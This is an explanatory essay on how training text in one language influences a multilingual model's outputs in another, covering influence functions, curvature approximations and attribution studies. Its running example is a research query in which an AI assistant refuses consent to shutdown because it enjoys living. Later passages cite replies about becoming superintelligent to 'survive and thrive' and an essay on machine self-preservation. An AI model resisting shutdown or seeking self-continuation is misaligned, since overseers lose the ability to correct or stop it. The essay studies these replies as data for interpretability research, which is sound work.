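# Shared multilingual representations and the influence of training data across languages

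## What it means for text in one language to influence answers in another

A multilingual language model is trained on text in several languages and can read and write all of them. Cross-lingual influence is the effect of a training text in one language on what the model predicts in another. For example, training on an English short story can make a certain Korean sentence more probable. Some researchers estimate this effect for individual texts, while others study how much of a model's internal processing is shared by every language and how much is specific to one.

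In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined an exchange in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over, adds "we need to shut you down", and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses in English, saying that it enjoys living and learning. The researchers searched for the English training texts that most increased the probability of this reply. They then translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, left the training texts in English, and measured whether the same texts still influenced the reply. An English novel and a Korean sentence share almost no written characters, so if the novel affects the Korean reply, something other than shared characters must explain the effect. The overlap was not quite zero, because both translations kept the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" in English.

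### How a text leaves its mark

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training consists of comparing those probabilities with the token that does come next in a real text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: 0.69 if the model gave it 50 per cent, 4.6 if it gave it 1 per cent. For a whole sequence $z$ of $T$ tokens, Grosse and colleagues add up the penalties:

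$$\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its behaviour. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next texts. The trained model holds no copy of these texts, and each one influences it only through its contribution to those steps.

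English and Korean text pass through the same set of parameters, which makes cross-lingual influence possible but does not guarantee it, because a model might use different parameters for each language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) asks whether the company's model, Claude, has a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel or a core common to both languages. If the languages were fully separate, English text could not influence a Korean answer.

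A language model converts incoming tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. The model's representation of a piece of text at a given layer is the vector of internal activity that encodes the text there. Researchers also identify features, which are directions or units in this activity that respond to a recognisable property of text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from low-level features, which respond to specific words or phrases, to high-level features, which respond to things like sentiments and plans. A feature is language-agnostic if it responds to the same content in much the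 same way in any language.

### Which data mattered, and what the model computed

Training data attribution estimates which training texts contributed to a given output. The direct method is to leave one text out, retrain the model from scratch and compare the results. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it requires, because each text tested needs its own training run. An influence function is a formula that avoids this retraining. It uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how the trained model would change if one text counted slightly more or less in training.

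Grosse and colleagues study queries, each consisting of a prompt and a completion. They define a training text's influence as the estimated change in the natural logarithm of the completion's probability, given the prompt, if one more copy of the text were added to the training data. An influence of 1 means that the extra copy would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 means that it would raise that probability by about 11 per cent. In this approximation, removing a copy would change the logarithm by the same amount in the opposite direction.

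The estimate has two limits. First, it describes small changes around the model's final parameters, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training. If an English text mattered mainly early in training, by helping to build representations later used for Korean text, its score may well not reflect that. Second, they computed the scores on pretrained models that were smaller than the one behind the assistant and lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into a conversational product. The scores therefore concern how a pretrained model became able to produce such a reply, not why the finished assistant gave that reply over another.

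An attribution graph describes the steps by which a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Despite its name, it does not attribute that output to training text. To make one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, built from features that are easier to interpret. They then run the prompt and draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the candidate output tokens and the substitute's errors. The edges give the size of each node's direct effect on later nodes. Pruning the graph leaves a sketch of a circuit, which is a set of features whose connections together produce the behaviour.

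The two methods are easy to confuse because they use similar mathematics. Zhang and colleagues point out that both use gradients, deliberate perturbations and linear approximations, but one gives credit to training examples and the other to internal components. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, made the same distinction for multilingual models when they shifted the study of sharing between languages from parameters to data.

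For the Korean refusal, data attribution would rank training passages, and an attribution graph would map features. Neither can replace the other. The graph might contain a feature that is active for both the Korean and the English exchange without showing which training texts produced it. The ranking might put an English novel first without showing whether it ranks there because of a proper name, words that happen to translate words in the query, or its subject.

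### Surface overlap, translation alignment, abstraction

The most modest explanation is surface overlap, meaning that texts in different languages often share tokens such as names, numerals, punctuation, formatting and labels like "Human:". Each token has a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so when an English text changes how the model treats a token, the change also applies when that token appears in Korean text. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) summarises earlier work on how shared words and word fragments let a model reuse representations it has already learned, and notes that findings on the benefit conflict. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet, so it shares more fragments with English than Korean does. If surface overlap were the only explanation, we would expect English texts to matter more for the Turkish exchange than for the Korean one.

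The amount of token overlap between two languages depends on how it is counted. Digits and punctuation marks make up a small share of the vocabulary but a substantial share of running text, so *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) treats the number of shared tokens and their frequency as separate variables. Shared tokens can also differ in meaning, as with "gift", which means a present in English and poison in German. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) vary how similar shared tokens are in meaning as well as how many there are. If only tokens with the same meaning carried influence, spelling would be acting as a clue to translation, and this explanation would start to merge with the next one.

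Translation alignment is the explanation that the model gives a text and its translation similar representations. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) defines alignment similarly, as the mapping of inputs with the same meaning in different languages to similar internal embeddings. In the narrow form of this explanation, the model has matched phrases such as "shut down" with their Korean counterparts, and perhaps whole sentences too, as a phrase book does, but the languages share nothing more general. An English text then influences a Korean answer to the extent that it contains the English equivalent of that answer.

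Abstraction is the larger claim that the model encodes a theme, a relation or an operation independently of its wording, both within a language and across languages. For example, an English story might describe a lighthouse keeper who begs the authorities not to close his station. The story contains no computer or experiment, and no part of it is a translation of the Korean exchange. But if the model represents something like "a being pleads to be allowed to go on", the story and the exchange are both instances of it. Lindsey and colleagues use a simpler case, in which the model completes a sentence that asks for the opposite of "small". They split the task into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language for the answer. Abstraction in their sense would mean that a single component of the model performs the operation on any operand and for any language.

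### Predictions that separate them

Each explanation implies something about which English passages should influence the Korean version of the shutdown exchange.

| English training passage | Surface overlap | Translation alignment | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject, but the same labels, names or numerals | Influence | None | None |
| Translation of the Korean exchange, with no tokens in common | None | Influence | Influence |
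| Same theme in other words, with no tokens in common | None | Little | Influence |

To separate surface overlap from translation alignment, an experimenter can remove the shared tokens while keeping the meaning. A first step would be to drop the English labels from the Korean query. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) goes further and changes the vocabulary itself. Its hypothesis is that shared vocabulary provides anchors that let a model reuse a grammatical rule from its first language in its second, so removing the overlap should suppress the transfer. The design compares a fully shared vocabulary, one with only 1,000 shared tokens, and one in which even identically spelled tokens have different ID numbers in the two languages. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* changes the text instead, comparing the original script with a romanised version and with a cipher that shares characters but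 no tokens with the other language.

The same manipulation separates surface overlap from abstraction if the remaining passage is related in theme. The interesting contrast is between the influence of an English passage that is full of the query's names and numbers but is about something else, and that of a competing English passage that shares the query's theme but contains none of those names or numbers.

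Translation alignment and abstraction are harder to distinguish. The obvious test is the lighthouse story, a thematically related foreign text that is not a translation. However, the "little" in the table may be too low, because the story probably contains words like "close", "stay" and "please", whose Korean counterparts may well occur in the query. Matching words with a phrase book would then find some resemblance. A fair test therefore needs a story that would share few words with the exchange even when translated into Korean, or at least a comparison with unrelated passages that share as many words with the exchange as the story does.

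Even a clean positive result could come from a mixed route. The model might align the Korean exchange with its English equivalent, which might in turn resemble the lighthouse story through abstractions the model formed from English alone. The result would then rule out translation alignment as the whole explanation, but it wouldn't show that Korean text helped form the theme. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can both align translations closely and encode themes, and the alignment may be what connects Korean text to the themes. An all-English comparison helps locate the abstraction, because the narrow form of translation alignment makes no prediction about whether the English story influences the English exchange.

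### Alignment without translations

One plausible source of alignment is parallel data, training text in which a passage and its translation appear together. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, explain why. When a Finnish sentence follows its English original, the model can attend to the English while predicting the Finnish, and it will have a lower loss if it encodes the English in a form useful for that prediction. Over millions of pairs, this would push the two languages' representations together. If alignment depends on such pairs, it should weaken or vanish when researchers remove translated text from training, and otherwise it should survive.

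If languages still aligned in a model trained without translations, the result would matter beyond how models are trained, because the alignment would itself be a form of abstraction. A model that never saw "shut down" beside its Korean counterpart could only match the two by how each is used in its own language, including what people shut down, what happens before and after, and who objects. It would then be representing the phrase independently of its wording. This would still be a more limited abstraction than recognising a plea for survival in a story about a lighthouse.

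This inference needs qualifying because removing parallel data eliminates only the most obvious source of alignment between languages. Names and numerals shared across languages could provide the first correspondences, from which alignment then spreads. In that case, surface overlap would account for part of the alignment usually credited to translations. Leino and Tiedemann caution that similarity between translated sentences may partly reflect tokens common to both, such as named entities. Code-switching, which mixes languages without translating between them, could also help the model align them.

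In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual explanations of alignment (shared word fragments, similar input distributions and shared parameters) all assume one model trained on several languages together. They ask a stricter question about models trained separately, each on a single language, with no shared parameters. If the representations of two such models still matched after a simple conversion, they argue, this would be evidence of language-agnostic conceptual representations that arise purely from the texts. Such a match would not amount to cross-lingual influence, because an English text can't change a Korean model that never trained on it. For influence, the similar representations have to be in one model and draw on the same parameters.

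## Why similar internal representations produce influence across languages

Whether training on an English text changes a Korean answer depends on how similar their gradients are, not just on whether they use the same parameters. For a single weight matrix, this similarity is the product of two simpler ones, the similarity of the model's internal activity on the two texts and the similarity of the corrections that training would make. The influence formula compares the gradients in this way and adjusts for how easily each parameter moves.

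### The influence formula

Grosse and colleagues estimate the influence of a training text $z_m$ on a query as

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\,(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$$

The function $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability the model gives to the query's completion after its prompt. Its gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability most steeply. The gradient of the loss on the training text points towards making that text less probable, and training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The influence is positive if learning the English text moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the Korean completion more probable, and negative if it makes the completion less probable. It is zero if that direction is at right angles to the gradient of $f$ once curvature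 is taken into account.

The matrix in the middle is an inverse curvature. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the pulls of all the training texts cancel out. A new text adds a pull of its own, and the parameters shift until the resistance of the other texts balances it. In any direction, this resistance grows with the curvature of the loss. The parameters therefore move a long way where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it is steep. With one parameter, the shift would be the pull divided by the curvature. With billions, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$, and multiplying by its inverse replaces the division:

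$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)-\theta^\star \approx -\epsilon\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

Here $\theta^\star$ stands for the parameters at the minimum and $\epsilon$ for the extra weight on the new text. One more copy in a training set of $N$ texts has a weight of $1/N$, so it changes the log-probability by $\mathcal{I}_f/N$. Since $N$ is the same for every candidate text, dividing by it doesn't affect their ranking.

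### Curvature in a network that has not settled

The Hessian version assumes that training ended at a unique minimum, but Grosse and colleagues give two reasons why it usually doesn't. Many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before it converges, so the curvature can be negative in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature would reverse the predicted shift. They therefore use the Gauss-Newton matrix $\mathbf{G}$, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. This matrix never has negative curvature, and adding a small constant $\lambda$, the damping term, to its diagonal guarantees an inverse.

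The substitution also changes what the score estimates, from the result of retraining with one more copy of the text to what Grosse and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. This function starts from the trained model and lowers the loss on the added text, with one penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for moving its parameters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Under the Influence* that the standard repairs to the Hessian shift the target away from leave-one-out retraining. For the shutdown exchange, the score therefore estimates how much a little more weight on an English passage would change the trained model's Korean reply while the rest of its behaviour stayed nearly fixed.

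Even $\mathbf{G}$ is too large to compute in full. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, which in this example have a million entries each. One, $\mathbf{A}$, comes from the layer's inputs, and the other, $\mathbf{S}$, comes from the error signals that reach the layer during backpropagation. Grosse and colleagues use an eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, which keeps the directions that $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ define but estimates the curvature separately for each pairing of a direction from $\mathbf{A}$ with one from $\mathbf{S}$. This requires storing another million numbers but approximates $\mathbf{G}$ more closely.

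The influence calculation covers only the multilayer perceptrons and treats the attention parameters and token embeddings as fixed. The scores therefore leave out the most direct effect of surface overlap, in which training on one text changes the embedding of a token that also appears in another. Shared tokens can still raise a score because they also produce similar activity in the layers above.

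### Two similarities multiplied

Take one weight matrix $W$ in a multilayer perceptron and one token position in a text. The matrix receives a vector of activity $a$ and produces $s = Wa$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, yields a vector $d$ that gives the rate at which the loss would rise with each entry of $s$. This is the error signal. The weight $W_{ij}$ carries activity from input $j$ to output $i$, so its gradient is $d_i a_j$. For the whole matrix, the gradient is the outer product of the two vectors:

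$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = d\,a^\top$$

A second text, with activity $a'$ and error signal $d'$, has the gradient $d'a'^\top$. The inner product of the two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and this sum factorises:

$$\sum_{i,j} d_i a_j\, d'_i a'_j = \Big(\sum_i d_i d'_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j a_j a'_j\Big) = (d\cdot d')(a\cdot a')$$

The activity $a$ depends on the text up to and including the current position. The error signal $d$ depends on the tokens that come next, so it reflects what training would push the model towards. Two texts influence each other through this matrix only if both their activities and their error signals are similar. Because $f$ is minus the loss on the query's completion, the minus signs in the influence formula cancel, and the score is positive when the product is positive.

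Shared parameters alone are not enough for training in one language to influence another. Suppose English text activates one half of the inputs to $W$ and Korean text the other half. Then $a\cdot a'$ is zero, and training on English changes only the weights that Korean doesn't use. The network would in effect contain two separate models, even though every parameter is formally available to both languages.

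The similarity also has to hold in the model's own coordinates. If English activity is $(1,0)$ and the corresponding Korean activity is $(0,1)$, swapping the coordinates makes them match perfectly, yet their inner product is zero. A match that appears only after such a conversion, like the one Zhou, Salhan and colleagues looked for between separately trained models, is not enough for influence. Alignment within a single model may also be insufficient if the measure allows such a conversion.

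Similar activity doesn't produce positive influence if the error signals disagree. An English passage and a Korean one might both describe a machine facing shutdown, but if the machine consents in one and refuses in the other, training pushes the model in different directions. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) gives a small example in which even a shared token doesn't guarantee positive influence. It uses the word "not" in four made-up pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge how the second sentence in each pair relates to the first. The gradients are measured at the embedding of "not", so the input is identical each time and any difference comes from the error signal. The gradient similarity is 0.34 for two examples that use the word in the same way, but −0.12 when the correct labels differ and −0.05 when "not" is part of "not only ... but".

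The size of the error signal also matters. At the readout, the final matrix that turns internal activity into a score for each token in the vocabulary, the error signal is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the token that came next. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses this to show that the length of the readout gradient is the length of the error signal times the length of the activity vector. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the error signal is close to zero, so the text has little influence at that position however well its representation matches the query's.

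### What curvature does to the product

Undamped K-FAC keeps the two factors separate. Its inverse acts on the error signal through $\mathbf{S}^{-1}$ and on the activity through $\mathbf{A}^{-1}$, which turns the product into

$$(d'^\top \mathbf{S}^{-1} d)\,(a^\top \mathbf{A}^{-1} a')$$

These matrices reduce the weight of directions in which activity or error signals are large across the training data generally. For example, suppose that English activity is always $(3,1)$, Korean activity is always $(3,-1)$, and each language supplies half the data. Their cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the two lengths, is 0.8. But $\mathbf{A}$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $a^\top\mathbf{A}^{-1}a'$ is $9/9 - 1/1 = 0$. The weighting reduces the contribution of the first entry, which the languages share, from 9 to 1, and the second entry, which differs between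 them, contributes $-1$ and cancels it.

Real models have something like that large shared entry. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of models from several families on randomly chosen maths problems with their activity on exam questions. Most of the similarities were positive, although the texts weren't particularly related. A high raw cosine between an English sentence and its Korean translation therefore means little without a comparison with unrelated sentences, and it can't be treated directly as a factor in the influence score.

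With damping, or with the separate curvature values of EK-FAC, the expression changes from a product of two factors to a weighted sum over pairs of an input direction and an error direction. Each term still multiplies agreement in activity by agreement in error signal, so both are needed.

### Why influence can rise faster than alignment

Because the similarities in activity and error signal are multiplied, influence grows faster than either one when both increase. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an English and a Korean text have a cosine similarity of 0.2 in both activity and error signal in one model, and 0.8 in both in a larger model. The product rises from 0.04 to 0.64, so influence grows sixteenfold while each similarity grows fourfold, assuming that the lengths of the vectors and the curvature stay the same. If only the similarity in activity rises to 0.8, the product is 0.16.

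The steep rise in cross-lingual influence with model size that Grosse and colleagues report could therefore come from a more gradual improvement in the alignment between languages' representations. It doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model has a new kind of representation.

A text's gradient for one matrix is the sum of the outer products at all its positions, so comparing two texts means adding up the products for every pair of positions. A training passage of 512 tokens and a query of 100 give 51,200 pairs for each matrix. Many small positive products can add up to a high score, and large products of opposite sign can cancel. A single cosine between two sentence representations leaves out most of these pairwise comparisons.

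Grosse and colleagues can use EK-FAC to divide an influence score among layers and among the tokens of the training passage, because the score is a sum over both. The division by layer is straightforward because the approximation treats layers as independent. The division by token must be interpreted more carefully, because the activity at each position already contains information from earlier tokens, and the error signal contains information from later ones. For example, a full stop could receive a large share of the score because the model gathers information about the sentence there, even if deleting the full stop would change little.

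### Similar content is not enough

The formula implies that ranking training texts by how similar their representations are to the query's should give a different order from ranking them by gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or shared words. Methods that used the same source of information agreed moderately well. Gradient methods agreed little with the others, and the level of agreement varied by task but was stable across models. These results show that one kind of ranking can't substitute for another, but without retraining, the comparison can't establish which is closer to the true effect of the data.

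Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reason for such disagreements in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They put five English benchmarks into seven answer formats each, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data, which gave 35 datasets in which subject and format varied independently. They computed gradients on the answers alone and left out the embedding and readout tables, so that shared answer tokens could not produce similarity directly. Across eight models, datasets with the same answer format had a gradient similarity of about 0.4 even when their subjects differed, after a correction for noise within each dataset. Datasets with the same questions but a different class of answer format had a similarity of about zero.

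Agreement in error signal is an obvious possible explanation, since the format determines what the model has to produce. But a question that calls for a letter probably also puts the model in a different internal state from one that calls for true or false, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the error signal. The data were also short supervised answers in English, and Kim and colleagues point out that the influence of pretraining documents on generated text is a separate matter. If the pattern did hold across languages, a Korean multiple-choice question on chemistry might be influenced more by English multiple-choice questions on history than by an English encyclopaedia article on chemistry.

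### When the languages have different output tokens

The need for matching error signals is a problem for influence across languages. Even after similar contexts, the correct next token is usually an English word fragment in an English text and a Korean one in a Korean text. The two error signals at the readout therefore have their largest entries in different places. Their inner product may be close to zero, in which case influence between the languages has to arise in some other way.

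Ren and colleagues divide the effect of a training step into two channels that separate these cases. They consider a single step of gradient descent on one token $u$ and estimate the change in the log-probability of another token $o$, each in its own context. Unlike the influence formula, the calculation has no inverse curvature, because it concerns one actual step rather than the shift of a minimum. In simplified notation, the result is

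$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \underbrace{\eta\,(g_o\cdot g_u)(h_{L,o}\cdot h_{L,u})}_{\text{direct channel}} + \underbrace{\eta\,(w^\top g_o)\cdot(w^\top g_u)\Big(\sum_{\ell<L} h_{\ell,o}\cdot h_{\ell,u}+\kappa\Big)}_{\text{readout channel}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The vector $g$ is a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities. This is the readout's error signal with its sign reversed. The vectors $h$ are the model's normalised internal activity, with $L$ marking the final layer, and $w$ is the readout matrix. $\kappa$ is the number of matches between the tokens in the two contexts.

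The direct channel comes from changes to the readout itself. Its output factor, $g_o\cdot g_u$, is large mainly when the two texts have the same next token, or when the model assigns high probability to the same wrong tokens in both. An English text and a Korean text can therefore influence each other this way if both continue with the numeral 42, but mostly can't if they continue with ordinary words in different scripts.

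The readout channel comes from changes to the layers below the readout. The error signal reaches them by passing back through the readout, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $g$ by $w^\top$ gives the row for the correct token minus the average of all the rows, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the row for "water" resembles the row for its Korean equivalent, the signals that reach the lower layers can agree even though the correct tokens differ. Alignment therefore affects this channel through both the readout rows and the internal activity.

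Surface overlap is a separate term in the formula, $\kappa$. Ren and colleagues report that leaving it out hardly changes the ranking of candidates, with rank correlations usually above 0.999. Shared tokens can still matter because they can also make the internal activity more similar and, when they are the tokens to predict, increase the direct channel.

The split between the readout and the layers below it is exact for a small enough step, but the simple expression for the readout channel needs further approximations. Ren and colleagues treat each layer as linear and include only the error signal that reaches it directly, without passing through other layers. This lets them compute the score without backpropagation.

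### The translation test

To test whether the readout channel matters across languages, Ren and colleagues took 50 school maths word problems from GSM8K and 40 multiple-choice exam questions on biology and medicine from MMLU, all in English, and translated each into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. For each English item, they used their score to rank all the translations from the same collection, then counted how many of the top four were translations of that item. With a random ranking, the average fraction of correct translations in the top four would be 0.020 for GSM8K and 0.025 for MMLU.

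The average overlap between the tokens that the model predicted for an English item and for its translations was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direct channel could therefore contribute less than it would within one language. The table gives the share of correct translations for three instruction-tuned models under four ways of ranking the candidates.

| Model and collection | Similarity of final-layer activity | HyperINF | Direct channel only | Both channels |
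|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 0.125 | 0.694 | 0.488 | 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.085 | 0.370 | 0.445 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.356 | 0.450 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.150 | 0.450 | 0.689 | 0.745 |
| Llama3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.475 | 0.606 | 0.506 | 0.625 |
| Llama3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.370 | 0.645 | 0.830 | 0.930 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the readout channel raised MMLU accuracy from 0.488 to 0.625 and GSM8K accuracy from 0.445 to 0.600. It also helped on both collections in the other two models. One would expect these gains if part of the influence between languages passes through related rows of the readout.

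However, the direct channel did well on its own, especially on the maths problems. Numerals may account for some of that success, because translation normally leaves the numbers in a problem unchanged. The experiment reduced the overlap in output tokens but did not remove it. Using different numbers in each translation would better show how much influence crosses languages without that overlap.

Similarity of final-layer activity gave weak results, which fits the argument that similar representations are only one factor in influence. This is not strong evidence, because the baseline averages activity over all positions in a single layer, and other layers may align the languages better.

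HyperINF, a method that approximates influence functions from gradients and an estimate of inverse curvature, beat the two-channel score in one comparison, with 0.694 against 0.625 on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and did worse in the other five. In a related test, Ren and colleagues used an English maths question to retrieve a worked example from a multilingual store. The readout channel raised the accuracy of the top result from 0.861 to 1.000 with Llama3.2-3B, but lowered it with two Qwen models, from 0.484 to 0.468 and from 0.431 to 0.392. The tests had between 36 and 62 questions for the models whose numbers the researchers give, so these drops amount to one question and two questions.

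The sign of the score can also be unreliable if the model has not yet trained on the new data. Ren and colleagues checked their approximation against exact gradient products on such a model. It estimated the size of the effects well, but it was little better than chance at telling positive from negative. About 100 training steps largely fixed this. A high score from an unadapted model is therefore better evidence that two texts interact than that one would make the other more probable.

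The larger limit is that the test counts only translations as correct, whether or not they are the texts that would change the model's prediction most. Another maths problem that needs the same steps might have more influence than a translation, but it would count as wrong. The test also has no examples like the story of the lighthouse keeper, where only the theme connects the texts. A method that merely matched words with their dictionary equivalents could get a perfect score.

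### What aligned representations would produce anyway

The influence formula has no separate terms for spelling, translation and theme, so each can raise a score only by making activity and error signals more similar. If a model represents an English phrase and its Korean equivalent similarly, and training would correct the two in similar directions, the pair will have a high influence score. A high cross-lingual score alone therefore can't show anything beyond alignment between the languages' representations, and it may not show even that, because shared names and numerals can also raise the score.

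The same holds for the mixed route, in which a theme that the model formed from English alone reaches the Korean query through alignment. Suppose the activity and the error signals for the Korean shutdown exchange each consist of 0.8 times the corresponding English vector, plus a part that no English text shares. In the plain gradient product, every English passage then has 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) times as much influence on the Korean exchange as on the English one, so the passages keep the same order. A science-fiction scene that ranks first for the English exchange because of its theme also ranks first for the Korean one.

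## Attribution studies of which texts affect answers in other languages

The claim that influence across languages grows with model size comes from an experiment by Grosse and colleagues on two short English queries. For each query, they took the ten most influential English training texts and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. The English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest of the four models, and more in the larger ones. Some English texts therefore keep part of their influence when the query is translated, but the experiment doesn't show that any of them would rank near the top for the Korean query if Korean texts were also scored.

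### Ten texts, two queries and four models

The models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic built them for research, and they are not the models behind its assistant Claude. One query was the shutdown exchange, and the other was a statement of fact, with the prompt "Water is composed of" and the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". The researchers picked the ten texts by each model's scores, so the smallest and largest models had different texts.

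The paper presents the results as shaded cells, one for each text and language, which show the direction of the trend clearly but not its size. A general rise in scores with model size probably doesn't explain the trend. For seven other queries, the paper prints an influential text and its score for both the smallest and the largest model, and the score is always lower for the largest. For a question about how economists measure inflation, for example, it falls from 0.122 to 0.055. If the shutdown and water queries follow this pattern, English texts lost influence on the English versions as model size increased, while gaining influence on the Korean and Turkish versions.

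Testing whether English texts influence a Korean answer as much as Korean texts do would require scoring both against the Korean query and ranking them together. A Korean news story about a factory closing might well outrank every English text. The comparison also needs unrelated English passages, because English prose on any topic might have more influence on Korean in a larger model. The experiment ran in only one direction, from English texts to queries in other languages.

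Ten texts are also a very small part of what shapes a reply. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of the passages searched (tens of thousands of texts) accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores follow a power law, so a few are far larger than the rest. For the shutdown and water queries, the fitted curve is so heavy-tailed that its standard deviation is infinite. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, and a different fraction might have produced a rather different top ten.

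### Why the smallest model's texts lost their influence

For the shutdown exchange, the 810-million-parameter model's top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with the query but were at best vaguely related to it in meaning. One describes how Anglican churches in the American colonies had got used to "existing under their own authority". Another argues that an Israeli government without a majority has "no right to continue existing". The only connection seems to be that the assistant's reply contains the words "continue existing".

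The texts ranked most influential for the 52-billion-parameter model share few words with the query. In the first, a ship's computer named Hal tells the crew that it enjoys working with human beings and asks why they can't stay. The second is about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

Translating the query into Korean removes the English words that put the small model's texts at the top, so those texts should lose nearly all their influence even if the model aligns English and Korean rather well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that matching words supply 95 per cent of a text's score in the small model and 40 per cent in the large one, and that half of the remaining influence carries over to Korean in both models. The Korean score would then be 2.5 per cent of the English score in the small model and 30 per cent in the large one, a twelvefold difference even though both models connect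 the two languages equally well.

Grosse and colleagues report that larger models show more abstract matches within English and more influence across languages. Because of how they chose the texts, these two trends are not independent evidence. A cleaner design would take texts that have some influence on the English query in all four models, score them in each model, and compare the fraction of that influence that remains after translation.

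The water query partly checks whether influence across languages grows with model size only because different texts were selected for each model. The researchers found that for simple factual queries, the top 100 texts often contain the information needed to complete the statement in all four models. The small and large models' texts for the water query were therefore probably similar in content and wording. Yet the texts had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish versions in the small model and more in the larger ones. Different selections of text don't explain that gap well, so I think some of the growth with size is real, though this evidence comes from a single query.

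The labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" stayed in English in the translated shutdown prompts, but they can't explain this either, because the water query has no labels. They may still have raised the scores for the shutdown exchange.

Comparing Korean with Turkish does not isolate the effect of surface overlap, which should favour Turkish, because the two translations of the shutdown reply differ in content. The Turkish assistant states twice that it enjoys living and learning, while the Korean one says only that it likes living. The score sums the log-probabilities of every token in the completion, so an extra sentence can change it regardless of the alphabet.

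The scores also leave out any influence between languages that passes through attention or the token embeddings, and this influence may not grow with model size in the same way.

### Middle layers and abstract matches

Grosse and colleagues also divided the scores among the model's layers. Across 25,000 scores from 50 queries, the lower, middle and upper layers of the 52-billion-parameter model contributed about equally, but individual queries differed a good deal. For famous quotations and simple facts, including the English water query, most of the influence came from the upper layers. For maths, programming and translation into Mandarin, it came mostly from the middle layers. Replies in which the assistant played a dangerous AI also drew mainly on the middle layers, with some influence from the lower and upper ones.

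The researchers then re-ranked the 10,000 highest-scoring texts from the original search, measuring influence through one third of the layers at a time. One query was a reply in which the assistant says it aims to become superintelligent in order to "survive and thrive". With only the upper layers, the top text was about companies that adapt quickly enough to "survive and thrive". With only the lower layers, it was a piece that was about fake video but contained the word "superintelligent". With only the middle layers, it was an essay arguing that a machine with any goal would try to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

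The inflation query gave a similar result. The top texts for the upper and lower layers both contained "Consumer Price Index", the phrase the model had to produce. The top text for the middle layers discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending, but did not contain the phrase.

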